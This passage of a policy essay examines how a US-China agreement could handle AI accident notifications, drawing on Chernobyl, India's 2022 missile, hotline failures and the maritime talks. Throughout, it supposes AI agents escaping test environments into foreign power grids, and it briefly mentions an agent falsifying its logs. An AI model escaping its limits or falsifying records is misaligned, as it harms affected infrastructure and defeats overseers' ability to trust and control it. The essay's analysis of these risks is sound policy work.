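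The decision about military alert depends on the harm each mistake would do as well as the odds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that waiting an hour does China 10 units of harm if the intrusion is an attack, while a reprisal for an accident does it 100. A reprisal then makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 91%, so even the 75% that follows from silence isn't enough. If waiting would do as much harm as a mistaken reprisal, the threshold falls to 50%. Beijing has time to wait if an agent is copying files, but may not if it is about to shut down a hospital.

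In most cases a notice is a good reason to hold the alert level where it is. The receiver can wait to lower it until it sees for itself that the system has stopped. If Beijing has already raised its alert, it should explain this in its reply, since American sensors may have detected the change and American commanders will be asking the same questions about it. The decision may also have to go to national leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

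The receiving state benefits from warning its own operators whether the event is an accident or an attack. Its power companies may run the same software, and disconnecting a vulnerable program for a day does little harm if the warning turns out to be unnecessary. The warning can leave out its source. If it names the source, the press will probably report the notice the same day, and the sender will probably disclose less in its next one.

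Asking for help is harder politically, because it means admitting that Chinese engineers can't remove an American agent by themselves. Beijing also wouldn't want to give the company's staff access to its grid, since they might see more of it than the agent did. Chinese engineers can instead phone the company with questions and do the work themselves. Asking questions also helps Beijing judge whether the notice is sincere, because a sender that really wants the agent stopped has good reason to answer quickly.

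### Exploiting the weakness in a notice

A software flaw that let an agent into a Chinese power company probably exists in American power companies too, so Washington will worry that Beijing might use a notice about the flaw to attack those companies.

Beijing may gain less from a notice than it seems, because the agent has already used the flaw inside a Chinese network and the engineers there have the traces. A notice might save them a few days' work. Warning the program's maker at the same time also helps, and China has its own reasons to install the repair if its companies use the program. The risk remains, because many organisations take weeks to install repairs and a capable intelligence service needs far less time to exploit a flaw.

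Beijing would also lose by exploiting a notice, because Washington would put less information in the next one or stop sending them. That loss matters to a government that expects to need more notices, but much less to one preparing for war, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it to deter exploitation in that case.

The India-Pakistan agreement restricts passing information to third countries but not using it against the sender. An AI agreement could add that the receiver may use a notice only to protect people and systems from the event. Washington could hardly verify compliance, but any misuse that came to light would at least count as a violation of the agreement. The safest course is to leave the company's test environment out of the notice, because a company may take months to redesign a weak one, and in the meantime anyone who wanted to steal its models would know where to attack.

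China has a similar worry about the accident itself, because an agent that has spent three days in a power grid has probably sent a good map of it back to the company's servers in the United States, where American intelligence agencies might obtain a copy. The more precisely Washington describes where the agent went, the more believable its notice becomes, and the clearer it becomes to Beijing that Americans have the map. Beijing will ask Washington to delete the map, and Washington can agree, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists.

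## When no notice is sent or no one answers

Even if an agreement gets the trigger, form and reply right, states may still not use the line. In 1986 the Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish scientists had nearly located it. In 2022 India took two days to explain a missile that had come down in Pakistan. In four crises since 1999, China has either not answered American calls or not used a working line.

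### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23am on Saturday 26 April. Moscow first mentioned it in public at 9pm on Monday, almost 68 hours later.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) recounts events in Sweden hour by hour. Radiation rose at some of the country's measuring stations on Sunday, but the institute began collecting their readings systematically only on Monday. By then gate monitors had gone off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, as staff were leaving. A leak at Forsmark seemed possible, so the plant evacuated everyone who wasn't needed there, about 600 people according to Christensen's *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (1986).

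Then a research centre 200 km down the coast reported high readings too. Shortly after noon the news reached defence scientists who ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear tests. They concluded from the mix of radioactive substances on their Stockholm filter that a reactor had had an accident. They used wind records to trace the air to the western Soviet Union, and by about one o'clock they had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. The first site suspected was the wrong one, the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety*.

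When Sweden's diplomats and experts asked Moscow, Soviet nuclear officials answered that they knew of no incident, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. According to Time, the denials lasted six hours before a newsreader read a four-sentence statement. The statement named the plant and admitted that a reactor was damaged, but it didn't give the time of the accident or mention radiation. The authorities had evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the plant, the day before, so the government knew about the accident, though the officials who took the Swedish questions may not have.

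No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl accident, since its 1971 agreement with the United States covered only nuclear weapons and the convention on early notification came five months after the accident. Chernobyl is therefore evidence of what a government does without a duty to notify, but it can't show whether a duty would have changed the government's behaviour.

Until notice arrives, neighbouring states have to look for the source themselves. After Chernobyl, Sweden checked its own reactors first, then sent up air force jets, partly to rule out a nuclear-powered satellite falling from orbit. A Chinese electricity company with an unexplained intruder in its systems would also begin with its own staff and software. Its search would be harder, because fallout can be traced back along the wind, while an AI agent can arrive through rented servers in an uninvolved country.

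### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, widely identified as a BrahMos, which came down near Mian Channu, more than 100 km inside Pakistan, and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the event the next evening, and India's defence ministry acknowledged it on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, so the first explanation was at best incomplete. India would have done better to send Pakistan the bare facts within minutes and leave out the cause.

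None of the agreements between the two countries quite fitted the accident. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and this missile carried no warhead. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of missile tests, but only for ballistic missiles, and this missile was not ballistic and its launch was not a test. The closest fit was a 1991 agreement on airspace violations, but it was written with military aircraft in mind and provides for sharing the results of an investigation through diplomatic channels, not for an immediate alert.

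The two armies also have a hotline between their heads of military operations. Bloomberg reported that month, from unnamed sources, that India hadn't used it to warn Pakistan, and that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. Neither government has published a record that would confirm or refute this. If the report is right, India didn't call even though the line worked and Pakistan had watched the accident on radar.

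The missile was in the air for only a few minutes, so a notice could not have helped anyone take cover, but Pakistan could have learned from it that no second missile was coming. An AI agreement that required notice based on where a system went, regardless of whether it was nuclear, ballistic or new, would have covered this accident.

### American calls to Beijing

According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer calls on the presidential hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the collision near Hainan in 2001. Their account is second-hand and doesn't include the times of the calls or the names of the callers.

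The embassy bombing is the closest of these cases to an AI accident, because it was an accident that looked like an attack and Washington wanted to say so. American aircraft killed three Chinese journalists, and Washington insisted that it had picked the wrong building from outdated maps. President Clinton spoke to President Jiang by telephone on 14 May, a week after the bombing. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the two governments disagreed about who was at fault, the Chinese pilot was missing and China held the American crew.

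The next two cases involved the telephone link between the defence ministries. China left it dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline. Karson and Koh write that Beijing never formally suspended it, but cancelled several related military talks, which made the link unusable in practice. On their account, a clause that banned only "suspension" would not have covered what China did.

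During the balloon incident of early 2023, China failed both to give prompt notice and to take a call. A Chinese balloon drifted across North America for days before China's foreign ministry explained that it was a civilian airship blown off course. By then, Americans were photographing it from the ground. If the explanation was true, China should have notified the United States as soon as it lost control of the craft. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused.

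### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Chinese officials have explained some of these refusals. In August 2022 the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, blamed the tension entirely on the United States and said that communication required sincerity. In February 2023 another spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a call because it had used force against the airship. In both cases China treated the call as something the United States had to earn by behaving well, while the Americans saw it as a safety measure.

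Another argument is that a crisis line rewards risky conduct. Suppose American surveillance planes fly along the Chinese coast every week. Washington holds back partly because it fears that a collision could escalate. A dependable line reduces that fear, so the flights can continue, or come closer, at less risk to the United States. On this view, China weakens its own deterrent every time it answers. Two Chinese ministers came close to making this argument in 2023. Foreign Minister Qin Gang complained that American "guardrails" meant China shouldn't respond when attacked. Defence Minister Li Shangfu, speaking in Singapore, asked why the incidents all happened near China and recommended that foreign ships and aircraft stay away.

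The argument makes sense for patrols that a government chooses to fly. It is much weaker for an escaped AI agent, since no company runs a careless test just because a hotline exists. But a Chinese official could adapt it by arguing that Washington has less reason to regulate its laboratories if it can settle each accident with a quick notice. Al-Sayed (2026), an American critic who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, has a similar worry. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed thinks a centre for messages between states could obscure safety failures that are the developer's responsibility. Al-Sayed would still build the channel, but considers it pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

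A state that stays silent also puts itself in danger. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some strategic-scale non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. If a Chinese company's agent got into an American military network, Beijing would badly want Washington to believe it was an accident, and not answering the telephone would make that harder.

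Some Chinese experts want more hotlines. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can step in. Karson and Koh also see a possible good sign in Xi's remark, after the Beijing summit of May 2026, that the two sides should make better use of their diplomatic and military channels. It's a weak sign, because similar remarks have come before.

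### When contact worked

Ruhl lists the Six-Day War of June 1967 among the crises that Washington and Moscow used their hotline to try to calm. One message from that week closely resembles an accident notice. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet crews in the Mediterranean could have mistaken those aircraft for the start of an American intervention. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

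A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance. Two days later Kosygin used it to warn of Soviet military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack before the US election. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* describes what it calls unfounded rumours that the United States planned to strike islands China claims in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart over the defence link that he would call before any attack: "It's not going to be a surprise." The United States did not attack, and China took no drastic action.

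It's hard to know how much the call contributed, because officers from the two militaries, including some from China's Southern Theater Command, had held a video meeting on crisis communication just before it, on 28 and 29 October. When the story of Milley's reassurance came out in 2021, Republican politicians accused him of going behind the president's back, and he had to explain to the Senate that he had coordinated his calls with the Pentagon. An official who sends an honest notice about an AI accident could face the same accusation, and a written duty to notify would be a good defence.

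### Why nobody can say how well hotlines work

Ruhl says hotlines are hard to judge because most of the traffic is secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line to see what changes. Another problem is that leaders who want to avoid a war are more likely both to use a hotline and to show restraint, so a peaceful ending after a call is weak evidence that the call helped. Neither Johnson nor Kosygin wanted to fight over the Middle East, and they might have avoided it by exchanging telegrams instead.

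The public cases aren't a fair sample either. We know about Milley's calls because journalists described them in a book, and about unanswered calls because American officials complained. A routine exchange between duty officers that quickly cleared up a misunderstanding would probably never become public.

None of the four crises in which China didn't answer led to war. This is evidence against the claim that silence leads straight to disaster, though four cases can't tell us much about a rare and catastrophic event. Ruhl sees China's habit of ignoring crisis lines as all the more reason to work on them, in the hope that Washington and Beijing will develop the kind of shared habits that Washington and Moscow developed after 1962. A sceptic could conclude from the same record that the effort should go elsewhere.

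A reviewer can still measure whether the line is being used by tracking how long the other side takes to confirm a message, how many questions get a real answer, and whether either figure gets worse when relations between the states deteriorate.

### The maritime talks as a test

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement is the best available test of whether talks between the United States and China can survive disputes, because Godek and Elmgren model their standing AI dialogue on it and it has been through several disputes since 1998. The record is mixed. The two countries met in Qingdao in June 2019. In October 2020 China's defence ministry announced that maritime talks would take place before the end of the year, but in December the American command complained that nobody from the Chinese side had joined the scheduled meeting. The Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to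 impose their own agenda. The talks were held again in 2021. China cancelled the next round in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the talks resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts.

By 2026 the meetings were running normally. Global Times reports a working group meeting in Hawaii in May and a second in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, held together with the annual meeting. The officers reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027.

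The mechanism lasts, as Godek and Elmgren argue, but it pauses when relations are at their worst. The balloon, for example, crossed North America during the long break after August 2022. A navy can discuss near-collisions twenty months late without much harm, but an accident notice is useless if it has to wait for relations to improve.

China cancelled the meetings in 2022 but never withdrew from the agreement, which is partly why the talks could restart under the same name. A drafter can build on this by putting the duty to notify in a separate clause from the dialogue, so that Beijing can cancel a meeting to show its anger without also stopping the notices.

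The newer talks on crisis communication have produced less. The working group first met by video conference in October 2020, and both sides agreed on the need for timely contact in a crisis and joint assessment afterwards, according to the release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020). China's defence ministry counted the Washington meeting of November 2026 as the group's fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. UA.News and Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* both call it the first. If the Chinese count is right, the group met only four times in six years, rarely enough that reporters mistook it for a new one.

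Diário de Notícias reports that American statements after the September summit didn't mention the memorandum on crisis communication that China had announced. The two countries' defence ministers had already agreed in October 2025 to set up military channels, two years after the presidents agreed to restore them. The two governments have probably not been using these channels, since they keep announcing them.

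### Keeping the line in use

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking", much like the routine exchanges that Karson and Koh recommend. Test messages wouldn't have restored contact in 2022 or 2023, because the equipment was working. But if the two contact points exchange a message every day, Washington will know within a day if Beijing stops replying, and can arrange another route before it has an accident to report. Someone in Beijing would also have to decide to stop replying, which is harder than ignoring one awkward call.

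About once a month, the test message should do more than check the connection. It should contain a question that the duty officer has to pass on, for example to a power company or a naval command, and the sender should time the answer. If every answer arrives during office hours, the line doesn't really work at night.

The two sides could run a yearly exercise with an invented accident, marking every message as a drill so that nobody takes it for a real notice. Al-Sayed thinks that short messages in a fixed format could push governments to work out technical and organisational questions they have put off, and an exercise would raise those questions sooner. The exercise should include at least one company from each country.

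Protecting the channel from unrelated disputes is the hardest part. The record only partly supports Karson and Koh's preference for civilian agencies. The presidential hotline isn't a military line, and it went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. Of the eight measures China announced after the Pelosi visit, five affected civilian cooperation, including talks on drugs and climate change. A civilian office would be a little safer, but a dispute could still disrupt it.

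Keeping leaders out of the first exchange should help more. To take Clinton's call in May 1999, Jiang would have had to decide what China thought of the bombing, with crowds outside the American embassy in Beijing. A duty officer who confirms receipt of a notice decides nothing. The presidents can refuse to speak to each other for a week while engineers on both sides compare logs. A clause could combine these points, again as an illustration:

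> The contact points shall exchange a routine message every day. Neither Party shall stop sending or confirming notices because of a dispute over another matter or because it has cancelled a meeting. A Party that confirms a notice does not thereby accept the explanation, excuse the event or give up any claim.

The last sentence should make it easier for Beijing to answer. The clause would not force China to reply in a crisis over Taiwan, but it would make silence a breach of a specific promise, which it wasn't in 2022.

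### What a yearly review could look for

According to Christensen, the Soviet Union had about 50 nuclear plants but had never acknowledged a nuclear accident before Chernobyl, although one in 1957 had reportedly killed or injured thousands. Its neighbours should have seen a clean record in an industry that size as a warning sign. Likewise, if one side runs millions of AI agents and sends no notices for three years, the reviewers should ask how it would find out about an accident before they take the lack of notices as a sign of safety.

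| Failure | Example | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The sender hides an accident it knows about | Chernobyl, 1986 | No reports at all from a large industry |
| No agreement covers the accident | The missile, 2022 | New kinds of system in use since the last review that the trigger doesn't mention |
| The sender explains only after others have noticed | The missile, 2022; the balloon, 2023 | Victims or journalists describe smaller events before any notice arrives |
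| The receiver has no settled position and so doesn't answer | The embassy bombing, 1999; possibly Hainan, 2001 | Test questions wait for a senior official's approval |
| The receiver refuses contact to show displeasure | The Taiwan visit, 2022; the balloon, 2023 | Cancelled meetings in related talks, and slower confirmations during unrelated disputes |
| The reviews themselves lapse | The maritime talks, 2020 and 2022 | No date or agreed agenda for the next meeting |

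By the last of these signs, the maritime talks looked healthy in November 2026, because the participants had already agreed on their topics for 2027. The AI dialogue did not look healthy by that measure, and its November session may never have taken place.

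## What notification cannot do, and what could be added

Even if the American company finds its runaway agent within an hour, Washington sends a notice, and Beijing confirms receipt, believes the explanation and doesn't retaliate, the agent is still in the electricity company's network. EconoTimes points out that the public statements about the channel don't cover what happens after an alert.

### What a good notice leaves uncovered

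Notification can't prevent the accident being reported. It may help prevent the next one if the company fixes the weakness, but a duty to notify doesn't require the fix. A company could let an agent escape in March, report it properly, run the same test in the same environment in May, and report a second escape, and both governments would still have kept their promises. Ruhl therefore presents a hotline as one layer of a defence that should begin with prevention.

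The duty to notify also doesn't cover a government's deliberate use of AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If a Chinese intelligence service sends an AI agent into the control system of an American port, it won't notify the United States. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A clause on misuse could cover the criminals among these attackers, but not a government's own operations.

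Accident notification misses harms that build up slowly, because no single event prompts anyone to send a notice. A popular American coding model might keep making the same subtle mistake when it writes login software, and thousands of Chinese companies might install that software over eighteen months. There is no accident to report, and the model's developer sees only satisfied customers. Karson and Koh reasonably leave such problems out of an emergency channel, but someone still has to tell the Chinese companies about the mistake.

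A bilateral duty to notify does little for third countries. If a Chinese company's agent shuts down a container terminal in Kenya, China doesn't have to notify the United States, because the harm is elsewhere, or Kenya, because it isn't party to the agreement. The break-in at the Australian health portal would have fallen outside a US-China duty for the same reasons.

Some systems act too fast for a notice to arrive in time. Suppose an American AI agent strays into a Chinese bank, whose automated defences trace it to a rented server and knock the server offline. An American hospital uses the same server, and its automated defences strike back at the bank. All this takes forty seconds, while CATALINK's designers estimated that a single message would take at least ten minutes. According to Ruhl, experts call war at this pace "battlefield singularity" in China and "hyperwar" in the West. Software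 could save some minutes by sending the notices, but an agent that falsifies its logs could also falsify a notice. A notice sent by a human can still influence the next decision, such as whether to retaliate for the hospital. Slowing the first forty seconds would require a limit on what automated defences may do on their own. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement doesn't set such a limit for banks, because it concerns military decisions.

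A duty only to notify also requires no one to act. The draft article suggested earlier goes further by requiring the sender to try to stop the action, but it gives the victim no right to receive help. Washington could keep its promise even if the American company stopped the agent on its own servers and then, on its lawyers' advice, refused calls from the Chinese engineers while copies of the agent kept running in the power grid.

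### Whether a hotline is a way to look busy

Notification leaves much uncovered, and critics suspect that governments like hotlines because they require so little of them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that an alert system is easily within reach for both countries, but that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, similarly considered another American idea insufficient after the summer's escapes. That idea was to ask the laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

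A harsher version of the criticism is that a hotline makes rules less likely, because after each accident officials can announce that the hotline worked and take no further action.

But the hotline could not have displaced a rule on AI development in 2026, because none was on offer. At the APEC meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same week, his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence. Proposals for pacing AI development had persuaded neither government. AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and if negotiators had refused the channel as too weak, they would have got nothing stronger in return.

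This reply holds only while nobody is proposing binding limits. If Congress came close to passing them in 2028, opponents could cite a well-regarded hotline as a reason not to. The Cold War offers some reassurance that modest communication measures don't prevent limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than two months after setting up their hotline in 1963, and agreed on their first missile limits the year after their 1971 agreement on accidents. But in both cases, the two governments already wanted the limits.

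A better protection against a hotline for show is to let outsiders see whether anyone uses it. The two memoranda that the American and Chinese militaries signed in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on encounters at sea and in the air, are both voluntary and confidential. *In Confidence*, by Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that outsiders therefore can't tell whether either side is carrying them out. The best evidence outsiders have comes when a government publicises a dangerous encounter, which probably means the memoranda aren't working. If an AI channel were also voluntary and confidential, a government could take credit for it without sending any notices. Governments could publish the yearly number of notices and the usual time to confirm them without revealing technical secrets. The domestic reporting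 clause proposed earlier would also help, because it obliges each government to impose at least one rule on its own companies.

### Possible additions and their price

The parties could fill some of the gaps later. Each addition would require them to give up some secrecy or some freedom to act, and the table lists the additions roughly in order of how much they would give up, from least to most.

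| Addition | What a side must disclose | Whether the other side can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | How its officials use certain words | Yes, by having both sides classify the same past events |
| Consultation after each incident | The cause, the timeline and the repairs | Partly, against traces in its own networks |
| Mutual assistance | The experts and tools it could lend; for the victim, what it can't handle alone | The list, in an exercise; the effort, hardly |
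| Advance notice of military tests and deployments | Dates, area and type of craft | The craft and the area, usually; the software, no |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Starting date and approximate size | Poorly |
| Joint containment | Live data on where a system has spread, and ways of shutting it out | Whether the system stops, quickly; other uses of the data, no |
| Wider membership | The same notices, to more governments | Better, since more countries have evidence, but leaks are harder to trace |

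**Glossary.** Agreeing on definitions reveals nothing about any system, but it may take longer than expected. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that "loss of control" has many different definitions in China. Officials from each state could test a draft glossary by separately labelling the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins and comparing the results. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would reveal slightly more, because a list of tests shows which dangers a government takes seriously and which it can't yet measure.

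**Consultation.** Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue would include consultation and review after incidents. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and time for Chinese questions. It quotes Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the United States could influence China simply by being honest about what it observes. Chinese experts could compare such a briefing with what Hugging Face had published, but would have to trust the account of OpenAI's internal systems. Regular consultations would also suit the faulty coding model, which never produces an emergency.

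After Chernobyl, states adopted a second convention, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Under it, each party tells the agency which experts, equipment and materials it could provide. When a request comes, each party still decides whether to help, how much and on what terms. An AI version could list engineers who are allowed to take a call from the other country, and exercises could test whether they answer.

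Providing the tools would be harder than providing the people. The model best able to find the flaw in a Chinese power company's software might be one that American law keeps from China. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in mid-July it still limited the stronger one, Mythos 5, to approved American users. Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, calls giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", even for defence. An American team could run the model itself and send back the result, but the Chinese company would first have to hand over a copy of its software and logs, and many companies would rather shut down for a week than do that.

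**Military tests and deployments.** An advance notice can disclose little about a military test. The 1988 US-Soviet *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each side to give a missile launch's planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The launching side chooses the size of the impact area, and for a submarine launch it need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires two weeks' notice of only one large exercise a year.

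A similar notice for a test of uncrewed boats could give the dates, the area and the number of craft. The other side's radar could confirm most of this, but not whether people or software were steering the boats. A notice of deployment would be much harder to check, because a software update can make a remotely controlled boat autonomous overnight without changing its appearance.

Ruhl suggested notices of training runs but doesn't explain how anyone would verify them. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training one large model or answering customers' questions. Trump also revoked the presidential order that Ruhl took as a domestic model, in January 2025, so the United States would need a new domestic rule before it could give China reliable information about training runs.

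The size of a training run is also a weak predictor of whether an agent will escape. A notice of hazardous tests would be easier to give and probably more useful. Before a missile launch at sea, governments warn ships and aircraft to keep out of an area, and according to the Department of State's account of the 1988 agreement, these warnings need not identify the hazard. Similarly, a laboratory about to test an agent's hacking skills could ask its government to announce which internet addresses might produce strange traffic between Tuesday and Friday. Chinese network operators could then check traffic against the list. They shouldn't ignore traffic that matches, though, because an attacker could use the announced period as cover.

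In **joint containment**, the two governments would act together to stop a system, as in Ruhl's case of a third country's runaway AI, with only minutes to act. Each could block addresses and close cloud accounts in its own territory while sharing a live list of infected machines. Both would see fairly soon whether the agent had stopped. But each side's intelligence service could also learn from the list where the other was vulnerable, and from the speed of the response how much control the other government has over its own networks. The governments would have to rehearse because they couldn't negotiate this in minutes, and a rehearsal would disclose nearly as much as a real response.

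**Wider membership** would solve the problem for Kenya and Australia. Brookings imagines the bilateral talks growing into a more structured global institution, perhaps modelled on existing international networks of specialised regulators. Even the choice of forum would be contentious, because the current network of AI safety institutes started in 2024 without China, and China has promoted a separate organisation.

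In a large voluntary notification group, any member can use another's silence as an excuse to stop. Russia voluntarily announced its missile launches to other countries for years, then stopped around 2008 because the United States and others weren't doing the same, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The binding notices between Washington and Moscow continued. The two governments could start smaller by promising to warn any country affected by an accident in their territory, whether or not that country has signed an agreement.

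### Whether small agreements grow

Many supporters of a minimal agreement expect it to lead to something larger. Brookings thinks red lines might enter the dialogue after a long period of confidence-building. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the substance will come only once the two sides trust each other. The US-Soviet agreements after 1971 are the best evidence for this hope, but they support only part of it.

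The 1973 *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* was much broader than the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 but did much less. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the two governments promised to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a nuclear conflict threatened. The promise also covered conflicts between other countries, which filled a gap in the 1971 agreement. But the 1973 agreement created no office, form or deadline. Negotiators had spent more than a year on it, and Henry Kissinger, one of its main architects, later dismissed it as having achieved little.

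The 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* initially required only two kinds of notice, both about missile launches, but it let the parties add others. By the mid-1990s the centres were handling messages under about ten further agreements. They never took on crisis management, which the governments left to the hotline and diplomats.

The 1988 launch agreement filled a gap in the earlier texts. The 1971 agreement covered only some launches, and the warnings to ships didn't have to mention missiles. President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982, and negotiators included the idea in the draft of a larger arms treaty, START. In May 1988 the Americans suggested signing it separately. According to Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side agreed on a Sunday and sent a draft very like the American one. The foreign ministers signed two days later.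 START I followed in 1991 and added details of the radio signals that missiles send during tests.

The 1987 and 1988 agreements both reaffirm the 1971 agreement by name, so they are connected to it. But most of the notices that the centres took on came from treaties that limited weapons or allowed inspections, and there is little sign that notification led to those limits. The timing also points to politics. Little happened between 1973 and 1987, although Reagan's proposal was pending for the last five of those years. It became acceptable under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a different relationship with the United States.

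The American and Chinese militaries meant their 2014 agreement to grow. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) provides for gradually increasing the "scale and frequency" of notices by adding annexes. It began with two, on changes in defence policy and on observing each other's exercises. The sides are supposed to exchange lists of the notices they have sent two weeks before a yearly review. The National Interest's *MOUs* describes a push for results before the APEC summit that November. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), the retired Chinese officer Zhou Bo called that autumn's agreements the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had managed to conclude.

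The two memorandums did grow a little in September 2015, when the one on notification gained the procedure for calls on the Defense Telephone Link and the one on encounters gained rules for aircraft. After that, the United States wanted notice of missile launches, while some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to CSIS. Neither side accepted the other's request. China can't have objected to launch notices in principle, because it exchanges them with Russia under an agreement that runs until 2030, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement Entered into Force*.

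The cyber agreement of September 2015 came closer to what an AI channel would need. Washington and Beijing agreed to respond promptly to requests for information and help about malicious cyber activity, and planned a ministerial dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and well they did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Lynch and Johnson's *Joint Statement* named the FBI and the intelligence agencies among the American participants, and the ministries of public security and state security among the Chinese ones. The two governments also planned a hotline for disputes about requests, which gave emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) its title. Anger prompted the agreement more than trust did. Nine days before the summit ended, Obama had called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets an act of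 aggression.

A request about the agent in the electricity company would have fitted this procedure except for the word "malicious". Yet in September 2026 the two governments announced a new channel instead of extending the old one. When Kimmel wrote of something short-lived, he was referring to the promise not to steal trade secrets, which was made at the same summit as the old procedure.

These cases can't establish that binding agreements grow and voluntary ones wither. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved dramatically in the late 1980s, while relations between Washington and Beijing worsened after 2015, and either set of agreements might have fared differently under the other's politics. The American and Chinese memoranda do show that a clause inviting additions isn't enough to produce them. A drafter should therefore ask whether the first AI agreement would be worth having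 if nobody ever added to it.

The launch notices of 1988 passed that test. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still exchange them, even though the outlook for reviving arms control between them is poor. The negotiators were able to finish that agreement in days because they had spent years on the text while it had no chance of becoming law. American and Chinese officials could likewise draft annexes on consultation and mutual assistance in advance and keep them ready until political conditions improve.
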